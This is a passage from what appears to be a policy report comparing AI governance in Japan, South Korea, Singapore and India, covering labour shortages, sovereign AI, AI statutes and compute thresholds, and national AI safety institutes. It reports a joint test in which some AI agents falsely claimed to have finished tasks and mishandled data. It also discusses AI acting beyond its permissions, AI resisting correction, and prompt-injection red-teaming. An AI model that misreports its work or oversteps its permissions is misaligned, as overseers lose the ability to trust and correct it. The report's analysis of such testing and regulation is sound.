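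The causation could run the other way, because automation might change a country's age structure by affecting who migrates. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robots cannot have influenced, and got similar results. The relationship held when they allowed for regional differences, and they checked that it was not distorted by South Korea, the fastest-ageing country and the fastest adopter of robots. This counts against the idea that the link is specific to East Asia.

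Acemoglu and Restrepo's study provides only limited evidence about AI. It leaves out Japan, because the robotics federation changed what it counted as a Japanese robot in 2000, and it ends in 2014, before companies could buy language models. More importantly, it found that ageing had no effect on the adoption of computers. In their model, older workers do service and support work, and their wages fall as the population ages and they become more plentiful. A chatbot that drafts letters competes with those workers. By this theory, an ageing country has a reason to buy AI that runs a welding robot, but no special reason to buy AI that does office work.

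Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the effect came from the mix of ages, not from slower population growth. It is therefore separate from the effect of a shrinking workforce in the example above. Japan and South Korea have workforces that are both ageing and shrinking. The study did not cover attitudes to risk.

### India and Singapore

India will gain about 156 million people of working age by 2050, more than twice as many as Japan has now. Yet *Factory Robots Hit 5 Million as Asia Drives Growth* (Jungco, 2026) describes India as one of Asia's fastest-growing robot markets in 2025, so companies evidently also automate for reasons other than labour shortages. Indian ministers also have to worry that AI could replace workers and make it harder for young people to find their first job. This helps explain why India's government presents AI as a way to spread growth and public services rather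 than as a substitute for missing workers.

Singapore's population is ageing, but the country also relies heavily on migrant workers, and the government can issue more work permits when employers run short of staff. Its robot density of 873 is the second highest in the world, but this is a poor measure of its need for labour. The robotics federation explains that Singapore has few manufacturing employees, so a fairly small number of robots produces a high density.

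A shortage of workers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to concentrate on present harms and say little about catastrophe. India lacks the labour shortages of Japan and South Korea, but its guidelines and summit declaration suggest that it does not say much more about catastrophe than they do. Italy's working-age population will shrink slightly faster than Japan's, yet Italy belongs to the European Union, which has binding rules for the most capable models. These countries also differ in other ways, and a handful of cases cannot settle whether labour shortages explain how much governments say about catastrophe.

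### Less concern or a higher cost of caution

A labour shortage could influence officials in two ways. Having committed so much to AI, they might persuade themselves that catastrophe is unlikely. Or they might consider catastrophe as likely as others do, but still reject delaying AI because a delay would harm a country short of workers more than other countries.

Two governments that agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about delaying its adoption if delay costs one of them more. Suppose each would give up 100 years of national output to avoid a catastrophe. In the first country, a one-year delay costs 1% of a year's output, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. In the second, ageing has doubled the cost to 2%, which raises the threshold to 1 in 5,000. If officials in both countries think delay would lower the probability by 1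 in 7,000, the first should recommend it and the second should advise against it.

Official documents fit the cost explanation somewhat better. Japan's ministries put their footnote about uncontrollable AI in the same annex as their caution against waiting for zero risk. Officials who had convinced themselves there was no danger would have had little reason to write that footnote. South Korea's refusal to slow development after a September 2026 call to do so fits either explanation.

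Only some limits on AI would make it harder for a country to cope with ageing. Japan could support strict testing of frontier AI, or even a delay in training it, and still install robots that lift hospital patients, because those robots do not need the most capable models. A delay would do much more harm if general-purpose robots turned out to depend on the newest models, because it would also hold back the machines that an ageing country needs most. Nobody yet knows how dependent these robots will be, so officials who cite ageing as a reason to reject every limit on frontier AI are claiming more than the demographic evidence supports.

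### Sovereign AI

Labour shortages give a government a reason to use AI, whether the AI is domestic or foreign. Sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country controls and can use without another country's permission, needs a separate justification. President Lee Jae Myung's government justifies it as part of its aim to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, alongside the United States and China. Because that aim depends on ranking, South Korea loses ground whenever it slows down and its rivals do not.

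Through its main programme, the national foundation model project, the government supports companies that build large general-purpose models with Korean technology, evaluates the models and selects among them. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports growing doubts about whether the evaluations are sound, what the selected models are for and whether they can compete with the best foreign ones. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council, said in August 2026 that officials should review whether the project was still viable, but that South Korea had to keep its own ability to build frontier models, in this project or another.

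*Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, put current support for domestic developers at the equivalent of about 500 to 735 graphics processing units, the chips that companies use to train AI. He estimated that a model comparable to Mythos, one of the most capable American systems, would take about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion) for hardware alone. That is roughly 14 to 20 times as many chips as current support provides. Bae was still trying to persuade the finance authorities in July 2026.

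He said the government was pursuing two strategies in parallel. One is to build domestic models for public services and industry, which is also what a country short of workers needs. The other is to explore investing in models that can compete with the world's best.

Japan's government says it wants to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. In 2024 its economy ministry began GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers pay for the computing power to train foundation models. In March of the same year, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which funds shared computing capacity and foundation models built in India. Both governments want models that work well in local languages, which foreign companies may not prioritise.

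A country behind the frontier can fairly argue against slowing down alone. Its developers are not building the most dangerous models, so a pause at home would put it further behind and remove little danger. South Korea could reasonably argue this when it had a few hundred chips, but the argument weakens as the country catches up. It would fail if Bae got his 10,000 chips and Korean engineers used them to train a model as capable as Mythos. A government that plans to reach the frontier therefore has reason to prepare for severe risks before it gets there.

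### Mythos and the June 2026 export control

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws on its own and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, demanded limits on access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter for ordinary users. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it suspended the service for everybody. The government lifted the limits after 18 days, according to ZDNet Korea's *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐…"韓도 위험평가 체계 갖춰야"* (2026).

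These events gave foreign governments reason to fear that somebody would use such a model to attack their banks or power stations, and that they themselves would lose access to a model they had come to rely on, perhaps for defence against those same attacks.

On 16 July, at a briefing chaired by the president, Bae announced that South Korea would train its existing domestic models on security data and have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. He wanted to use the model in the public sector first, and warned that AI made it easy to find and exploit weaknesses. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, attributes the plan to the brief American clampdown, which had exposed the danger of relying on foreign technology for national defence.

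Four days later, Bae said that governments would probably try harder to control frontier models because they were "almost like nuclear weapons". He was talking about states treating the models as strategic assets, not about extinction, and he used the point to argue that South Korea should have one. In August, Ha similarly warned that export controls could return at any time and that unequal access to leading models could lead to gaps in national capability.

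Researchers at the Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank affiliated with South Korea's National Intelligence Service, gave a more detailed account in early July. According to ZDNet Korea, they noted that Anthropic had suspended much more than the US government had asked it to, so the effect of a control depends partly on what a company decides to do. They also noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model right after the suspension. In their view, sovereign AI should include "continuity of access" to foreign frontier models as well as the ability to build domestic ones. Continuity of access is a more realistic goal than independence for a country so far behind, because it can pursue access through contracts and diplomacy while its own developers catch up. The researchers also wanted the intelligence service to take the central role in AI security, but their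 think tank's affiliation with the service is a reason to treat that recommendation with some care.

India's central bank named AI as a new kind of operational risk in its *Financial Stability Report*. Lalitagauri Kulkarni connected this to the American episode in her Business Standard column, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). She observed that more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access in less than two weeks, and worried that a single company held such advanced hacking capability. She concluded that India should build institutions that can judge when a frontier model is safe enough for Indian conditions. This is one commentator's view, not government policy, but it is closer to the catastrophic-risk framing than the summit declaration was, because the proposed safeguard depends on what a model can do.

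The evidence for Japan is weaker. Park includes Japan among the governments investing in domestic models and computing to depend less on foreign suppliers. That is consistent with a security motive, but Japan had been funding domestic models since 2024, so the investment does not by itself show that Mythos or the export control changed officials' thinking.

The remedies for the two fears can also conflict. A Korean model as capable as Mythos would protect South Korea from being cut off, but it would also be one more model that thieves could steal or insiders could misuse. Japanese and Indian models would add to that risk. The planned cybersecurity model poses a smaller version of the problem, because attackers could also use it to find flaws. Sovereign AI would make catastrophic misuse less likely only if its owners also tested their models for dangerous abilities and guarded the weights,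 and a government can buy chips without ensuring either.

The South Korean researchers proposed testing models through a national risk assessment system that focuses on what a model can do in cyberattacks. The country's AI Basic Act relies instead on training compute, but a small model trained on the right data could be capable of dangerous cyberattacks and still fall below a compute threshold.

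## Severe AI risks in Korean and Japanese law

South Korea and Japan each adopted a general AI statute, largely to promote the industry. The Korean act imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models. The Japanese act imposes no such duties, but since October 2026 a Cabinet Office working group has been drafting some that would be enforced by penalties. Singapore and India have no general AI statute. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and on laws for particular sectors and harms, while India applies existing laws, such as those on information technology and data protection.

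### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, and most of its duties concern present harms. Article 2 lists "high-impact" uses, which can seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. They include hiring, lending, medical devices, drinking water, nuclear plants and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company that supplies AI for these uses must plan for its risks, explain as far as technically possible how the system reaches its results, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records. These rules would cover a recruitment tool that marks down women.

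Companies must also tell people in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, label what a generative system produces, and clearly mark realistic fakes. These duties apply to the company that offers the tool, so someone who uses it to imitate a neighbour's voice has no labelling duty under the act, though other laws may punish the fraud.

The duty closest to catastrophic risk is in Article 32. As ZDNet Korea explains it, a developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks while building and running a system, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The act's enforcement decree limits this to systems that meet three conditions at once:

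- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in total to train the system;
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

Because all three conditions must hold, the ministry could exempt a very large model that only forecasts the weather, but it could not extend the duty to a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Article 32 also doesn't specify any particular danger, so how far it covers loss of control depends on what the ministry expects the submissions to include.

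### Which models reach 10²⁶ operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about one seventeenth of the Korean threshold.

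For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those parameters. The table includes two models whose developers published the necessary figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| The example above | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
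| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

The estimate leaves out most of the later training that developers now use to improve reasoning. The decree counts cumulative compute, so a model that starts below the threshold could cross it with further training.

Korean developers would find it hard to reach the threshold on the state's present support alone, which the science minister put at the equivalent of 500 to 735 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware, training to 10²⁶ operations would take four to six years without a break. With the 10,000 chips that the minister wants for a Korean rival to Mythos, it would take about four months. The safety duty therefore matters little for most Korean models today, although large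 companies also have their own chips. But it would probably apply to the model that the government most wants to build.

For now, the duty mainly concerns foreign developers. American companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, but several of those models have probably passed 10²⁶, since Meta had reached more than a third of that amount by 2024. The act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea, who submits the safety results for them.

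### Fines and amendments in South Korea

The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI or for not appointing a representative. If it neglects the Article 32 duty, the minister can order it to comply, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

The maximum fine is very small for companies of this size. Renting chips for 10²⁶ operations, at the speed assumed above and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $56 million, more than 2,000 times as much. According to a Cabinet Office table cited by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the European Union can fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, and American states such as California can fine them up to $1 million. An order from the ministry, and the publicity around it, would probably worry a developer more than the Korean fine.

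The ministry also said that it would impose no fines for a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. No company was therefore due to be fined before late January 2027.

Members of the National Assembly have been trying to amend the act almost since it took effect. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, even if they fall below the compute threshold. Its sponsors argue that the act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

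Legislators want many different things from the act, judging by the other bills. Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party proposed that companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. A bill from the small Progressive Party would add assigning and managing workers to the high-impact uses, and another bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. As of early August, all nine bills were still at an early stage. Most of them concern present harms or the burden on business, so legislators have taken up dangerous models in addition to their older concerns.

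### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about the risks. An outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案の概要* (2025), lists the ability to do AI research and the industry's international competitiveness first among the basic principles, and transparency and proper conduct third.

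The government's main power over companies is in Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the government gathers information about AI research and use, and analyses cases in which an improper purpose or method has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

This arrangement works fairly well for the harms in Japan's business guidelines, since officials can study a case after a complaint and other laws cover the worst conduct. But it is poorly suited to severe risks, because the analysis begins after someone has been harmed and a developer can decline to answer questions.

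The act also set up a strategy headquarters made up of the prime minister and all other cabinet ministers, and required an AI Basic Plan to guide policy. The government drew up its first plan in December 2025 and drafted a revision in June 2026. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft drew attention to AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Mythos in mind. It proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, and support for technology that detects AI-generated content. The draft set out what the government would do and did not require companies to cooperate.

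### The Cabinet Office working group

Japan was discussing binding rules for the most capable models before Mythos. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft on legal governance produced that February, lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked whether Japan needed a law for frontier models. That May, in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について（概要）* (2024), a government team suggested considering legislation to supplement soft law for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, perhaps with a joint government-industry body to apply it. The expert committee of February 2025 then preferred existing laws and voluntary effort, and the AI Promotion Act followed that advice.

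The Cabinet Office reopened the matter with a working group that first met on 28 October 2026. The group was asked to review the law in view of growing concern that highly capable AI could put lives in serious danger, through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Three of its seven members had worked on the 2024 party draft: the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chairs the group.

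On 11 November the group's secretariat presented a draft that 日本時事新聞 sets out in detail. It divides AI by capability and risks by type, which gives four combinations:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set capability | New binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The secretariat proposed four measures for the one combination that needs new law. Providers would have to take steps to keep their AI safe against the specified risks. They would report to the government so that it could gather information about those risks. The government could recommend that a provider take particular steps and, if necessary, issue an order with a penalty for disobeying it.

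The secretariat put the duties on companies that provide AI as a service because existing industry laws do not cover them. It thought criminal law, industry laws and guidance could deal with most people and companies that use AI. A duty on providers would fill the main gap in Habuka's case for relying on existing regulators.

### Members' objections and companies' requests

Members had raised most of their concerns at the October meeting, before they saw the draft. The minutes do not identify the speakers. One thought that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but failed in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another asked whether the state could demand a report while harm was only possible. Someone also pointed out that industry laws regulate AI close to the point of use, leaving model development and experimentation unregulated.

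Other members did not want an AI law to address every risk, particularly those that privacy and industry laws already cover. They warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. If Japan could not enforce the law abroad, it would mostly burden Japanese companies and would not reach the most capable foreign models. Members also discussed emergency orders and what to do about open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) when nobody knows who developed them and there is no one to receive an order.

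Members also questioned the use of training compute. One expected models to need less compute to reach a given ability, so regulators would also have to measure what models can do. The Korean decree has the same problem, because its fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless the government lowers it.

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November. Anthropic told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient. It supported binding rules that would apply only to developers of the most advanced models and require them to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach, opposed duties that would apply before a model's release, and wanted incident reports only where serious damage had occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to protect trade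 secrets and to treat foreign and domestic providers alike. All three companies sell AI or plan to. A law confined to frontier models would cost Anthropic much more than a small developer, so Anthropic's support is somewhat better evidence for such a law than a small developer's would be, although large developers can still benefit from rules that new rivals would find expensive.

### From the November draft to a bill

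The working group produced a fuller outline on 18 November. 日本時事新聞 reports that the outline listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious social disruption. It split reporting into two duties, reporting serious harm and answering the government's requests for information, and added a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute.

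The law would cover providers whose AI is capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm and is used to some extent by people in Japan. The same terms would apply to foreign and Japanese services. The group was reluctant to put the same duties on a company that merely builds another provider's AI into its product, and it considered leaving out specialised services that pose little risk by design. It had not yet said how to measure capability.

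According to the outline, the government wanted compulsory powers because some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told a conference in Paris on 9 November that Japan would review the act. The group still wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was inappropriate and that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change. It proposed "indirect" penalties, which would make companies liable for defying the authorities but not for poor safety measures in themselves. South Korea's act treats its safety duty in much the same way.

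A government AI strategy panel turned this into the outline of a bill on 27 November, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying a Kyodo news agency report, adds that providers would have to make their AI refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent it from overstepping its bounds, for instance by breaking into another company's servers. If the measures were inadequate, the government would make a recommendation, then issue an order, and then penalise a company that still refused to comply.

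*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at ¥100 million (about $628,000) for a company and a year in prison for an individual, and also mentions inspections of company premises. Faisal expects the government to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The 18 November outline set no maximum, and these figures could change before the Diet votes. If they don't, the maximum fine will be about 30 times South Korea's.

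### How far the Japanese bill covers loss of control

In the server example, an AI acts beyond its permissions, which is closer to loss of control than almost anything in Japan's earlier guidance. Stix and colleagues would usually call this a deviation. IT之家 calls the danger AI going out of control (失控), while the working group wrote more cautiously of unexpected behaviour. Neither the bill's outline nor the documents behind it require anyone to assume that AI might kill all humans.

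The bill also complicates Ichikawa's explanation that Japan prefers soft law because it does not share the anxiety about AGI. The explanation holds up insofar as officials justified the change by pointing to cyberattacks, weapons and companies that would not answer questions, which are all problems without AGI. But the bill would also require providers to guard against an AI's own behaviour before anyone is harmed. Japan has therefore proposed hard law for some of the concerns Ichikawa would attribute to anxiety about AGI, without adopting the language of extinction.

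A larger gap is that the duties would fall only on companies whose services people in Japan already use, so a developer could train a model and run it internally for months without coming under the law. An AI that resists correction might do so during that period. South Korea's duty is better here because it covers development as well as operation, although Korean officials would struggle to check what happens in a laboratory in California.

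An American model that is very good at finding software flaws might take only 10²⁵ operations to train and have two million users each in South Korea and Japan. South Korea's safety duty would not apply, because the model's training compute is a tenth of the threshold. The company would still have to tell users that they were dealing with generative AI, but this would not prevent a cyberattack. Japan could cover the same model under the proposed bill if officials found that it could play a central part in an attack. To determine this, they would need reliable tests of hacking ability and people who can run them, while South Korea needs only the developer's figure for training compute to apply its threshold.

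Japan is meanwhile pursuing reforms meant to speed AI adoption. 日本時事新聞 reports that a council on AI and digital reform, which first met on 22 October, listed the review of the AI act alongside questions such as how contracts made by AI agents should work and which tasks the law should reserve for licensed professionals. A separate panel, also under Shishido, began discussing AI liability on 24 November. According to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), it will consider who should pay when an agent buys something its user did not want or fails to cancel a hotel booking, and aims to report as early as June 2027.

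## The four AI safety institutes and their mandates

Japan's bill depends on tests of what a model can do, and each of the four governments has assigned such testing to an AI safety institute. None of the institutes can stop a company from releasing a model, and they differ widely in how well they can test one.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024, in a centre dating from 2022 | Announced January 2025 |
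| Host | IPA, a government IT agency | ETRI, a state research institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | IndiaAI Mission, with a network of academic partners |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; tasks come from the AI Basic Plan | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government designation | Government programme |
| Staff | About 30 in March 2026; 60 planned for fiscal 2026 | About 30 planned at launch | Researchers at the host centre | Mostly researchers at partner institutions |
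| Money | ¥8.8 billion extra in the fiscal 2025 budget | Through ETRI | S$50 million for the host centre | ₹204.6 million for the mission's safety work |
| Stated mission | Support government, act as a national hub, build international consensus | Lead safety policy, run experiments, anticipate new risks | Research testing, safe design, content assurance and governance | Develop safety research suited to Indian society and languages |
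| Hazards | Harmful or biased output, privacy, security; weapons tests planned | Hacking, national security, autonomous agents | Data leaks by agents, unsafe output in different languages | Deepfakes, bias, security flaws |
| Unreleased models | No general right; agreement with Anthropic | No general right; tests state-backed models | No general right | No general right |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None |

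Identical entries in the table can describe different situations. The Korean science minister can order a developer to comply with its safety duty and could use the institute's findings to do so, while India has no such duty to enforce. The staff figures are also hard to compare because Japan's 30 include part-timers and people who also work for other agencies. The row on hazards needs the most caution because it combines tests with published results, tests with unpublished results, research projects and plans.

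### Japan

Japan set up its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered it. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part, according to the institute's slides from July 2026 (J-AISI, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a human-centric state that maintains safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic risks to society, and it would fit trustworthiness equally well.

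The institute is best known for two guides. One lists ten things for developers and providers to evaluate, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A hospital with a new chatbot could use the evaluation guide to check whether it gives dangerous advice or treats some patients worse than others. It could then use the red-teaming guide to plan attacks, such as hiding instructions in a document the chatbot reads, record which succeed, and decide what to fix. In September 2025 the institute released free software and test data so that companies would not have to turn the guides into tests themselves.

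The institute came closest to publishing an evaluation of its own when it tried the red-teaming method on a prototype AI system. It used the trial to add detailed procedures and a report to the guide in March 2025. The trial improved the method but did not assess a product that people use, and the annual report gives no score for any named model. Both the trial and the guides fit the responsible-AI framing because they help companies check particular applications.

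Japan's Cabinet Office criticised this record in April 2026. Its plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), acknowledged that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself. The National Institute of Informatics had prepared a dataset for making Japanese-language output safer, and contractors including NEC had built an automated testing tool. The AI safety institute released both under its own name. It had not looked for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) or assessed whether AI might malfunction deliberately or steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and said the institute had therefore produced only guides for companies.

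If Japan's AI safety institute wrote guides because it could not afford laboratories, its output is little evidence of how seriously Japanese officials take severe risks. It is still some evidence of their priorities, since the government decided how much to spend. The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

The expansion began in December 2025. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million), 23 times the previous year's amount. Prime Minister Takaichi then told ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain, and the AI Basic Plan, as J-AISI quotes it, called for doubling the staff immediately. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for only 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

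The new work covers both kinds of risk. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to test whether frontier models can help people make chemical and biological weapons, and to evaluate deepfakes and copyright infringement. Its roadmap includes the implementation of AGI among the technical developments to plan for. But of the 13 officials the office wanted ministries to lend to the institute, five would work on safety guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and robotics, and three on AI security and national security. A separate Cabinet Office project summary describes planned tests for bias, data leaks, agents and robots, and gives higher private investment in AI as the goal. Japan is therefore adding tests for severe risks to an institution it still justifies largely on economic grounds.

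J-AISI reports that limits on civil servants' pay make it difficult to recruit specialists, and that having many partner bodies, each with its own rules for handling information, slows decisions. The March report listed six teams, but by July 2026 the institute's organisation chart showed three, including one for evaluation and research.

### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the launch that the institute was "not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Twenty-four companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium around it. The newspaper also reported a staff shortage, which it linked to the institute's position inside ETRI. The AI Basic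 Act, in the English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), includes an article on the institute, which gives the institute a firmer legal footing than the other three.

Korea AISI's interests are also closer to catastrophic risk than Japan's have been. Its *AISI Career* lists research to predict and respond to new risks as part of the institute's mission. When 정 visited the institute for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (2026), staff were testing Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous abilities in hacking, national security and autonomous action. The institute also translated the 2025 International AI Safety Report into Korean (Korea AISI, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026).

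The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026. At first it published only the models' names and what it had tested them for. ZDNet Korea reports that people in the industry attributed this caution partly to the embarrassment of showing how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. Kim has since promised to publish nearly everything unless the company objects, though some companies may remain anonymous.

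In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed results, from a test it ran with Singapore's institute. The testers gave AI agents ordinary instructions that involved sensitive data, and measured separately how well the agents did the work and how safely they handled the data. Agents that did the work well often still looked up, passed on or disclosed information improperly. For instance, an agent might send a courier a customer's address but attach the customer's whole file. Some agents also reported that they had finished tasks when they had not run the necessary tools.

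The test mainly fits the responsible-AI framing, because it concerns how reliable agents are in everyday work and does not require a malicious user. The agents' false reports are also relevant to loss of control, since a supervisor who relies on an agent's account of its work cannot correct what the agent leaves out. These reports do not show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. The two institutes replaced the models' names with letters, so a company choosing an agent cannot use the results to compare products.

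### The Korean director's interview

In an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, Kim described the institute's next steps and said its main achievement was the ability to find risks before a system goes into use. The institute had tested the models in the national foundation model project and helped assess AI for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they used it.

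It is unclear how much those tests affect the national project. iNews24 reported in August that the project's second round awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user assessments. Experts could consider safety, but the published breakdown had no separate score for it, so a model could apparently gain more from better coding than from better safety results.

The institute cannot correct this itself. Kim said the institute neither permits nor halts releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. This separation lets the institute work with companies that might be less open with a regulator, but it also lets those companies ignore a bad result unless the ministry steps in.

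Kim expected testing to become more expensive. For example, testers used to assess hacking ability by giving a model separate security problems. They now need to watch it find a weakness, enter a system and reach a goal, and to repeat the test many times. Kim asked the government for an isolated facility where Korean companies could run such tests without endangering other networks. He also wanted specialised private firms to do some of the testing, because checking whether a model helps people with dangerous chemicals requires different experts from checking whether it has addictive effects on teenagers.

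Kim's other plans concern people AI has already harmed. The institute hopes to open a portal in early 2027 where the public can report dangerous behaviour and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. Eighty volunteers had begun reporting errors a week before the interview. He also wanted companies to keep logs so that investigators could tell whether an accident came from a user's instruction or the AI's mistake.

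Kim does not separate present harms from the AI's own behaviour. He warned that agents could harm people who had never used them, and said that a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also thought that other AI systems would have to monitor agents, because people could not follow every step. These were among his main points, whereas Japan's business guidelines put similar concerns in footnotes.

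### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute instead of creating a new agency. IMDA, which regulates media and telecommunications and promotes the digital industry, had set up the centre with the National Research Foundation two years earlier.

The researchers study how to test models, design them safely and check the origin of AI-generated content. IMDA writes guidance for companies and provides toolkits such as AI Verify. The research can support that guidance. For example, the joint test with South Korea found that capable agents may mishandle data, which is a reason to follow the advice in IMDA's agent framework and give an agent only the access it needs.

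This arrangement lets the university recruit academics without first making them civil servants, and lets its researchers study problems that no regulator has yet decided how to handle. But the institute has no authority over companies, and part of its founding money came from an agency that also wants the industry to grow. IMDA could use the institute's findings in guidance, but Singapore has no general AI statute under which a failed test would block a release.

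Singapore's institute has published other evaluations, including a detailed report in June 2025 on a joint test of language models in different languages, which J-AISI lists. The later test with South Korea mainly serves responsible AI. The institute's research agenda is broader, and the section on loss of control in the 2026 Singapore Consensus goes well beyond what that test measured.

### India

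India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The government gave it a hub-and-spoke design, in which the ministry's IndiaAI Mission coordinates research done by universities and other partners. The government wanted to build on existing expertise and develop methods suited to India's languages and social conditions.

The mission selected 13 projects in two rounds. They include making models forget particular training data, reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and testing language models for security flaws. One project examines gender bias in models that give agricultural advice. A researcher could pose as a male farmer and then as a female farmer, ask the model the same question, and compare its advice on credit, equipment or crops. The project is clearly responsible AI work, and its results could directly help people who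 use these services.

The network appears to have produced research projects and tools, but no published evaluation of a frontier model comparable to the Korean and Singaporean test. Limited funding is one reason. The IndiaAI Mission originally budgeted ₹204.6 million (about $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, 0.2% of its total budget. That can pay for university projects, but not for a permanent team that tests every important new model.

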